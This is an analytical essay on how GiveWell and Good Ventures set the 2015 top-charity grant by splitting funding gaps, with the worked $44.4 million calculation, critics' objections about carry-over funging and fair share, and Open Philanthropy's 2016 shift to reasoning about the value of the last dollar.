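*Funging* means that the foundation waits to see what others give and then fills the remaining gap. The charity gets everything it needs, and the foundation spends no more than necessary that year. But individuals have no reason to give, because their donations only save the foundation money. Karnofsky thought most donors would not notice this on their own, but that GiveWell would have to tell them, because he didn't want its advice to appeal only to people who misunderstood it.

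*Matching* means the foundation gives a dollar for each dollar that others give. This doubles the effect of an individual's donation. Good Ventures had already tried it in 2013, when it offered $5 million in matching funds for GiveDirectly. With matching, however, individuals decide how much the foundation gives and to which charities. In the example, matching leaves $40,000 of the gap unfilled. If individuals had given $80,000 instead, full matching would have brought the charity $160,000, far more than it could use well. Matching programmes are also harder to administer.

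*Splitting* means that the foundation pays a fixed fair share of the gap, regardless of what others give. An individual's $10,000 then adds exactly $10,000 to the charity's funds. Some of the gap may stay open, as $20,000 does in the example, but the foundation can make sure its own money goes to the most valuable part. Karnofsky chose this approach for 2015 because it avoided the worst problems of the other two.

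Splitting works only if the foundation's share doesn't depend on a forecast of what individuals will give. Otherwise donors could expect the foundation to give less if they gave more, and splitting would become a less obvious form of funging. This was a change from 2014, when GiveWell had used such a forecast. Karnofsky settled on half partly because the figure was plainly unrelated to any forecast, and partly because it seemed reasonable for one large, committed donor to give as much as everyone else combined. He admitted that he didn't know the right long-term share.

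### How GiveWell arrived at $44.4 million

Karnofsky made an exception to the half share for "must-fund" gaps, which were so valuable that he wanted Good Ventures to fill them completely, whatever the effect on other donors. Good Ventures would give *X* or half of *Y*, whichever was greater. *X* was the sum of the must-fund gaps. *Y* was the sum of all the gaps, including the must-fund ones, that were significantly better than cash and a good fit for individual donors.

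These are the first nine gaps in GiveWell's ranking, in millions of dollars. Gaps with the same priority were tied.

| Priority | Charity | Type of gap | Size | Recommended grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deworm the World | Capacity-relevant | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| 1 | AMF | Capacity-relevant | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| 1 | GiveDirectly | Incentive | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | SCI | Incentive | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | GiveDirectly | Capacity-relevant | 8.8 | 8.8 |
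| 2 | Deworm the World | Execution level 2 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 2 | AMF | Execution level 1 | 43.8 | 16.3 |
| 3 | SCI | Execution level 1 | 4.9 | 0 |
| 3 | AMF | Execution level 2 | 24.0 | 0 |

The must-fund gaps were the capacity-relevant and incentive ones:

*X* = 7.6 + 6.5 + 1.0 + 1.0 + 8.8 = $24.9 million

For *Y*, Karnofsky added the first eight gaps, which came to $76.8 million, and half of the ninth:

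*Y* = 76.8 + 12.0 = $88.8 million

Half of *Y* was $44.4 million, which was more than *X*, so it became the recommendation. It was also far below the 5% budget. One reader, Jamie Cassidy, put the couple's capital at more than $5 billion, which would make the budget over $250 million, and Karnofsky agreed that this cap was not a constraint.

Karnofsky explained his choice of where to end *Y* less than any other step. He wanted *Y* to contain enough good options for individuals, but he gave no reason for stopping halfway through the ninth gap. Stopping after the eighth would have made the recommendation $38.4 million, and including all of the ninth would have made it $50.4 million. The formula kept forecasts of individual giving out of the calculation but still left a good deal to judgement.

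Some readers had expected Good Ventures to pay for all the must-fund gaps and half of the rest, a total of $56.85 million. Karnofsky replied that the must-fund gaps were part of the same pool, and that he wanted individuals to cover half of the whole pool in the long run. So Good Ventures paid for all of *X* and only about 31% of the rest of *Y*.

GiveWell funded the gaps in ranked order until the money ran out. When gaps were tied, it gave each the same number of dollars until the smallest was full, then divided what remained among the others in the same way. AMF received $22.8 million, Deworm the World $10.8 million, GiveDirectly $9.8 million and SCI $1.0 million. Good Ventures (2015) accepted these figures and gave a further $250,000 to each of four "standout" charities, which GiveWell considered promising but did not rate as highly. In its 2014 giving season, Good Ventures had given the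 four top charities a total of only $13.25 million.

### Why individuals were sent to the Against Malaria Foundation

GiveWell then advised individual donors to give everything to AMF. It rated AMF and Deworm the World equally on the quality of their work, but Good Ventures had filled Deworm the World's most valuable funding gaps, while AMF still needed about $27.5 million to fill its level 1 gap. GiveWell expected donors other than Good Ventures to give about $15 million by the end of January 2016, which wouldn't fill that gap even if it all went to AMF. SCI ranked second, ahead of Deworm the World, for the same reason, and GiveDirectly ranked last.

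The founders followed this advice themselves. In GiveWell's *Staff members' personal donations for giving season 2015* (2015), Karnofsky wrote that his own analysis favoured deworming over bednets, but he deferred to his colleagues, who rated the two about equally. He was also tempted by GiveDirectly, which he considered the strongest organisation of the four, but thought Good Ventures had already given it enough support. Another staff member, Natalie Crispin, liked the new ranking because she could give to the best unfilled funding gap without guessing what other individuals would do.

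GiveWell called the donations to AMF a good bet but a risky one. AMF had signed no new distribution agreements in 2015, and it could take two or three years to find out whether the distributions it funded with the new money had worked. GiveWell warned that it might recommend much less for AMF the following year.

### What happened afterwards

Of the $110.1 million that GiveWell tracked for 2015, Good Ventures gave the $44.4 million, the $25 million for GiveDirectly and $1 million for the standout charities. Other donors gave almost $40 million, including $21.3 million from eight people who each gave at least $1 million. Only one donor had given $1 million or more in 2014.

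Those other donors did not follow GiveWell's advice closely. They gave $19.4 million to GiveDirectly, which GiveWell had ranked last for them, and $15.4 million to AMF. In *GiveWell money moved in 2015*, Vipul Naik (2016) compared these results with his December forecast, which had a median estimate of $18.7 million for all the other donors. Most of his error came from GiveDirectly. He suspected that many of the largest gifts had gone to GiveDirectly, perhaps because Good Ventures' $25 million grant had encouraged other very rich people, or because they liked the simplicity of giving cash. He could not check because GiveWell does not publish where individual donors gave.

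If Naik was right, a large gift from Good Ventures had attracted other donors instead of driving them away. But that gift came months before the November recommendation, so we can learn little from it about splitting. GiveWell explained the very large gifts differently, saying that almost all of these donors had known about GiveWell before 2015 or heard of it from someone who had spent years talking to the staff. GiveWell thought that media coverage and new books, including Peter Singer's *The Most Good You Can Do*, had brought in many of the smaller donors.

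By June 2016, GiveWell was more confident that AMF could spend the money. GiveWell's *Mid-year update to top charity recommendations* (2016) reported that AMF had signed agreements worth $37 million for distributions in countries where it had not worked before. GiveWell kept AMF in first place and thought it urgently needed another $11.3 million. But there were new doubts about how well AMF checked its results. In Malawi, staff of the organisation that handed out the nets had also chosen which villages to survey, and in the Democratic Republic of the Congo 40–50% of the survey data was internally inconsistent.

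The funding gaps were also much smaller than in November. GiveWell now listed $29.1 million for AMF, partly because it counted only money the charity might need before the next November update, and partly because it had lowered its estimate of the worldwide net shortage. Deworm the World did not expect a lack of money to limit its work in the next six months. GiveWell had overestimated SCI's room for more funding in 2015 by $1.5 million because SCI had underreported its expected income. That error could have added at most about $0.75 million to the $44.4 million.

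GiveWell recommended no mid-year grants from Good Ventures. It thought Good Ventures had paid its "fair share" in November without giving other donors a reason to avoid the same causes.

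## Objections to splitting and the change of reasoning after 2015

Several readers of the November 2015 posts thought Good Ventures should have given more. Maxwell Fritz, commenting on GiveWell's post about splitting, wanted Good Ventures to fill the top charities' gaps completely and GiveWell to find other charities for the public, even if that list was harder to market. GiveWell didn't reply to him directly, but it did answer Peter Hurford, who had asked what would happen to an extra $10 million if every gap at the top charities were already full. GiveWell said it would most likely hold the money until new gaps appeared and encourage donors to consider waiting. It had no second list that it was eager to recommend, which made Fritz's proposal difficult.

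Jamie Cassidy made the longest case for filling the gaps. He doubted that funging would put many people off, because he thought most donors would never consider it and those who did might be happy to free up Good Ventures' money for other good causes. He worried more that splitting would put people off. GiveWell had found about $190 million of opportunities better than cash transfers, and a foundation that could easily pay for all of them was paying for about a quarter. He asked why anyone else should give their "hard earned cash" to the rest. He wanted Good Ventures to announce that it would look again in February and fund any remaining opportunities that were still better than cash transfers.

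Karnofsky replied that many donors to top charities would not want to free up Good Ventures' money, because the foundation also made controversial grants. Donors who did want to support those grants could give to GiveWell without restrictions. He agreed that most individuals would prefer funging, because they could then stop giving without the charities losing money, but he said the aim was to get them to help.

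Cassidy had also called the unfilled gaps a "terrible waste". Karnofsky answered that Good Ventures would keep the money and spend it later on the best opportunities it could find. His best guess was that current opportunities were better than later ones would be, but he was so unsure of this that he expected to lose little by waiting. Cassidy accepted that this was the critical point, though he suspected that more donors would soon be competing for the best opportunities, which favoured giving early. The policy of leaving gaps open to encourage other donors made sense only if Karnofsky was right that little would be lost by waiting.

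Nobody had tested whether full funding would drive donors away. Michael Dickens suggested trying different approaches in different years, or at different charities. Karnofsky said a year or two of data would not change his mind, because he was concerned about long-term incentives.

### What happens when gaps carry over

In August 2016 Carl Shulman, who did some consulting for GiveWell, pointed out a flaw in splitting itself. Karnofsky had written that the method would avoid "any reality or appearance" of funging. That is true within a single year, but if a charity's unfilled gap carries over, this year's donations reduce the gap that Good Ventures splits next year.

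Suppose that Good Ventures pays half of whatever gap exists each year, and that the unfilled part always carries over in full. An individual gives one extra dollar after Good Ventures has made its first grant:

| Years later | Cut in Good Ventures' grant that year | What remains of the charity's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $1.00 |
| 1 | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| 2 | $0.25 | $0.25 |
| 3 | $0.125 | $0.125 |

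After three years the donor has added only an eighth of a dollar to the charity's funds. Good Ventures has saved the other seven-eighths.

Real gaps don't all carry over. A net distribution may go ahead with fewer nets, or not at all, and later money cannot repair that. Let *x* be the share of an unfilled gap that disappears in this way each year, and *E* the lasting effect of the extra dollar. A share *x* of the dollar meets a need that would otherwise have gone unmet for good. The rest carries over, Good Ventures would have paid for half of it, and the remaining half faces the same prospects again:

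*E* = *x* + (1 − *x*)*E*/2, so *E* = 2*x*/(1 + *x*)

The dollar has a lasting effect of about 18 cents if 10% of the gap disappears each year, 40 cents if 25% does, and 67 cents if 50% does. A charity that grows because of early donations may also have a larger gap later, which works in the donor's favour.

GiveWell had told one commenter that a donation would have "a donated dollar's worth of impact this year". That statement is consistent with Shulman's argument, because the offset starts a year later, but few donors would have realized that "this year" mattered. One simple fix was for Good Ventures to split only the new part of each year's gap, though it would then have had less control over how much each charity received.

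### Fund everything or nothing

Ben Hoffman raised a more basic objection in *GiveWell: a case study in effective altruism*. He had worked with GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, and he wrote six essays on the recommendation. He argued that Good Ventures should give the top charities nothing if it had better uses for its money. Otherwise, it should fund them fully and keep funding opportunities until the remaining ones were no better than holding on to the money.

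Karnofsky's best guess in 2015 put Good Ventures in the second position. Hoffman illustrated the consequences with the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF), which GiveWell estimated saved a child's life for roughly every $3,500 it received. By not filling AMF's funding gap, Good Ventures left other donors the chance to save lives at that cost, but more children would die of malaria.

Hoffman also thought GiveWell was too worried about crowding out other donors. He argued that people who find a gap already filled can give to something else, and that their second choice is probably good too, since they chose a similar charity to begin with. This is the weakest part of his case. One reader replied that most of GiveWell's donors don't evaluate charities for a living and would choose much worse without its help, and that some would stop giving. In his second essay, Hoffman had called that possibility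 pessimistic but could not dismiss it.

In a 2017 reply to Hoffman, Karnofsky said he had favoured splitting because he guessed that full funding would do more harm than good overall: Good Ventures' dollars would do slightly more good, but other donors' dollars would lose more than that. He said he also had little time to decide and feared that a promise of full funding would be hard to withdraw.

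That answers the dilemma as Hoffman first put it, because a foundation can reasonably consider how its grants affect other people's giving. Partial funding can also be right for a simpler reason, unrelated to other donors: a charity's first few million dollars may do more good than Good Ventures' other options, even if its twentieth million would not. Hoffman recognized this and noted that most of the 2015 grants fitted such a policy. The main exception was the $16.3 million for AMF's ordinary work, beyond the money that would help it develop.

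### Whether half was a fair share

Even if splitting was right, Hoffman thought that half was too little for Good Ventures to pay. He estimated its eventual funds at $10 billion, or $500 million a year over 20 years. Other donors had given about $40 million through GiveWell in 2015:

500 / (500 + 40) ≈ 93%

He expected other donors to take on more over time, but still put Good Ventures' fair share "well in excess of 80%". He also compared Good Ventures' giving with an individual donor's. Good Ventures was giving the top charities about a tenth of what it could spend in a year. A donor who earned $80,000 and gave away $8,000 would match that by giving $800 to the top charities.

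The 93% figure compares everything Good Ventures could give to any cause with what other people gave to GiveWell's charities alone. A fair comparison would use those people's whole charity budgets, which Hoffman didn't know and suggested finding out by survey. But Good Ventures' share would stay above his lower figure of 80% unless those budgets totaled more than $125 million, about three times what the other donors gave through GiveWell.

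Karnofsky replied that he expected individual giving to grow, and that half was within his range for the long run. A share based on current giving would also have brought back the bad incentives he was trying to avoid. This explains why the share had to be fixed, but a fixed 80% would have been just as independent of any forecast. GiveWell's formula used a pool of $88.8 million, so an 80% share would have produced a grant of $71 million instead of $44.4 million.

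Hoffman would have preferred Good Ventures to start by trusting other donors. It could fund the charities fully, ask past donors about their plans, and pull back only if people stopped giving. A reader of Hoffman's shorter essay, *GiveWell and the problem of partial funding*, objected that the charities would end up with too much money if everyone else kept giving. Hoffman answered that Good Ventures could make a smaller first grant, watch what others gave, and fill the remaining gaps as they appeared. Karnofsky had already rejected this approach, known as funging.

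### Misleading donors and conflicts of interest

Hoffman argued that partial funding gave donors a false impression. They would assume both that Good Ventures considered the top charities among the best uses of its money and that it couldn't afford to pay for everything. He thought it very unlikely that both were true. He did not accuse anyone of intending to deceive, but he called the episode "funding gap theater" and suggested offering refunds to donors who felt misled.

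Karnofsky pointed out that GiveWell had published its reasons for leaving the gaps open. He also thought that people who never read those reasons were roughly right to believe that more nets would be distributed if they gave. The published reasons are a good defence against the charge of concealment, but Shulman's argument weakens the second point, since part of a donation to AMF might only have reduced a later grant from Good Ventures.

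Karnofsky had a weaker answer to the objection about conflicts of interest. GiveWell was advising the public where to give while advising Good Ventures how much of the charities' funding to leave to the public. Hoffman thought a charity evaluator in this position would be tempted to learn what Cari Tuna found persuasive and to shape its research accordingly. He recommended two honest arrangements. GiveWell could judge charities without considering Good Ventures' interests, or it could become a department of Good Ventures or Open Philanthropy and tell the public so.

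GiveWell and Open Philanthropy separated in June 2017, which resolved much of this objection because GiveWell no longer employed the people who advised Good Ventures on its other grants. The two organisations kept some ties, though.

### The last dollar

Open Philanthropy dropped the splitting formula for top charities at the end of 2016, for reasons that had little to do with most of these objections. Karnofsky (2016), in *Good Ventures and Giving Now vs. Later (2016 Update)*, still favoured splitting as the default for difficult problems of coordination between donors, but no longer used it to decide how much Good Ventures should give to GiveWell's charities. That decision now depended on the value of the *last dollar*, meaning the final money the foundation would spend from its present capital. Any dollar it saves now adds to that final spending, so a grant made today should do at least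 as much good as the last dollar would.

In 2015 Karnofsky assumed that the last dollar would do about as much good as a cash transfer. In 2016 GiveWell estimated that its other top charities did three to seven times as much good as cash transfers, though Karnofsky thought these estimates were probably too high. Under the 2015 assumption, Good Ventures should have given those charities as much as its budget of 5% of capital allowed.

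He now thought the last dollar might do much better than cash transfers. He might conclude that the welfare of future generations mattered most, which would favour scientific research or reducing global catastrophic risks, or that animals' suffering counted for enough to make farm animal welfare a better cause. Work on AI or biosecurity might turn out to need billions of dollars, or something he had not thought of might come up.

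To show how these possibilities add up, Karnofsky gave each of the four an independent 10% chance of leading to a last dollar five times as valuable as a gift to the top charities. The chance that at least one comes true is:

1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34%

Even if the saved money does no good in the other 66% of cases, its expected value is 0.34 × 5 = 1.7 times that of giving it to the top charities. Saving it therefore looks better, although none of the four possibilities is likely.

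The result depends heavily on the assumption that the four possibilities are independent. If they were fully correlated, so that either all of them came true or none did, the chance of finding the better use would be only 10%. The same calculation would then give 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, making the top charities twice as good as the last dollar. Some correlation seems likely, because a person who gives great weight to future generations will also tend to value work on AI and pandemics more highly.

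What the foundation does if none of the possibilities comes true matters too. Let *p* be the chance of finding the better use and *v* the value of the fallback, with the top charities' value set at 1. The expected value of the last dollar is:

5*p* + (1 − *p*)*v*

With full correlation, *p* is 10%, and the last dollar is worth more than a dollar given now only if *v* is above about 0.56. Cash transfers are below that threshold, at a seventh to a third of the top charities' value. But if Good Ventures could still find funding gaps as good as those of today's top charities, *v* would be 1 and the last dollar would be worth 1.4. The argument for waiting is therefore stronger if good opportunities in global health will remain later.

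Karnofsky presented the numbers as a very rough illustration and called his conclusion a "very tentative, unstable guess". Most of the change in reasoning since 2015 came from further thought and discussion, especially with Nick Beckstead and Shulman. Open Philanthropy's growth had also made it easier to imagine finding billions of dollars' worth of excellent grants. He admitted that the new standard was much less useful than the old one for judging a particular grant, because it depended so much on questions he could not answer.

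### Why Good Ventures still gave $50 million

On its own, the new view of the last dollar pointed towards giving the top charities as little as possible. Karnofsky nevertheless recommended $50 million, slightly more than the $44.4 million of November 2015. Alexander Berger and Elie Hassenfeld recommended the same amount.

One possible reason was *worldview diversification*, Open Philanthropy's practice of putting significant resources behind each worldview it finds highly plausible. A worldview here is a set of beliefs about what matters most, such as helping people alive today, reducing animal suffering or protecting future generations. The practice reduces the risk of committing everything to a mistaken view, and it builds staff and knowledge in areas that may later become priorities. But Karnofsky thought most of the arguments for it didn't apply to the top charities, or stopped applying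 after the first $10–20 million.

At least $30 million of the recommendation therefore needed another justification. Karnofsky gave two:

- **Avoiding abrupt changes.** His opinion of the last dollar had just changed and might change again. If Good Ventures followed each change fully, its giving to top charities could swing by more than $100 million a year, and neither the charities nor other donors could plan. He preferred to review the amount about once a year and to make any cuts slowly.
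- **Keeping some conventional giving.** Most people would recognise bednets as a good cause, while the case for work on AI risk relied on many unusual premises. When such work looked extremely valuable to him, Karnofsky worried that he was "misguided in a fundamental way", and he did not think he could deal with that worry by putting a probability on it. He also felt that a person giving away billions should not give a trivial amount to proven ways of helping poor people.

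These are sensible reasons not to cut the grant to zero, but they do not determine how large it should be. The $50 million was essentially the previous year's amount, rounded up. It also did not compete directly with other grants that year, because total giving was still below the 5% budget.

The update revived Hoffman's dilemma and made it more acute. Karnofsky now believed, however weakly, that Good Ventures had better uses for the money, which on Hoffman's reasoning meant giving the top charities nothing. Hoffman accepted that a foundation might reduce its support gradually, but wanted it to announce that intention at the start, and Karnofsky had no such plan. He answered that he did not trust his estimate enough to let it decide the matter alone, and that he cared about more than expected value. Someone who rejects both points will still find the $50 million inconsistent.

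Karnofsky set aside a modest amount of time in 2016 to think about the size of the grant, and spent nearly all of it on coordination with other donors. He did so because he worried that he was missing something basic, and because readers had criticised that part of the 2015 decision the most. Open Philanthropy (2016) published notes from one such discussion, held in May with S. Nageeb Ali, about matching and splitting. According to the notes, economists had not yet settled whether matching leads people to give half of what they would otherwise have given. Karnofsky admitted that he had focused on the wrong question, and concluded that the last dollar mattered more, both for this grant and for Open Philanthropy's work as a whole.

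### Good Ventures' support after 2016

Karnofsky made the last dollar and the division of money between worldviews a major topic for 2017. He believed Open Philanthropy could fairly easily give more than its new level of about $100 million a year, but he wanted better answers on both before giving much more.

Good Ventures did not return to the 2015 formula. GiveWell has since added a note to its original post explaining that Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy now set a budget for the top charities based on Good Ventures' total giving and other priorities. The size of the charities' funding gaps does not determine the amount.

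This change largely removed the problem Shulman had found. People who gave to AMF in 2015 shrank its later gap, but Good Ventures never applied the half share to that smaller gap, so their donations could not reduce the total grant through the formula. Some funging remains possible within the budget, because Good Ventures can move money to another charity if individuals fill AMF's gap first. The change also has a disadvantage for charities, because a larger funding gap no longer automatically leads to a larger grant.
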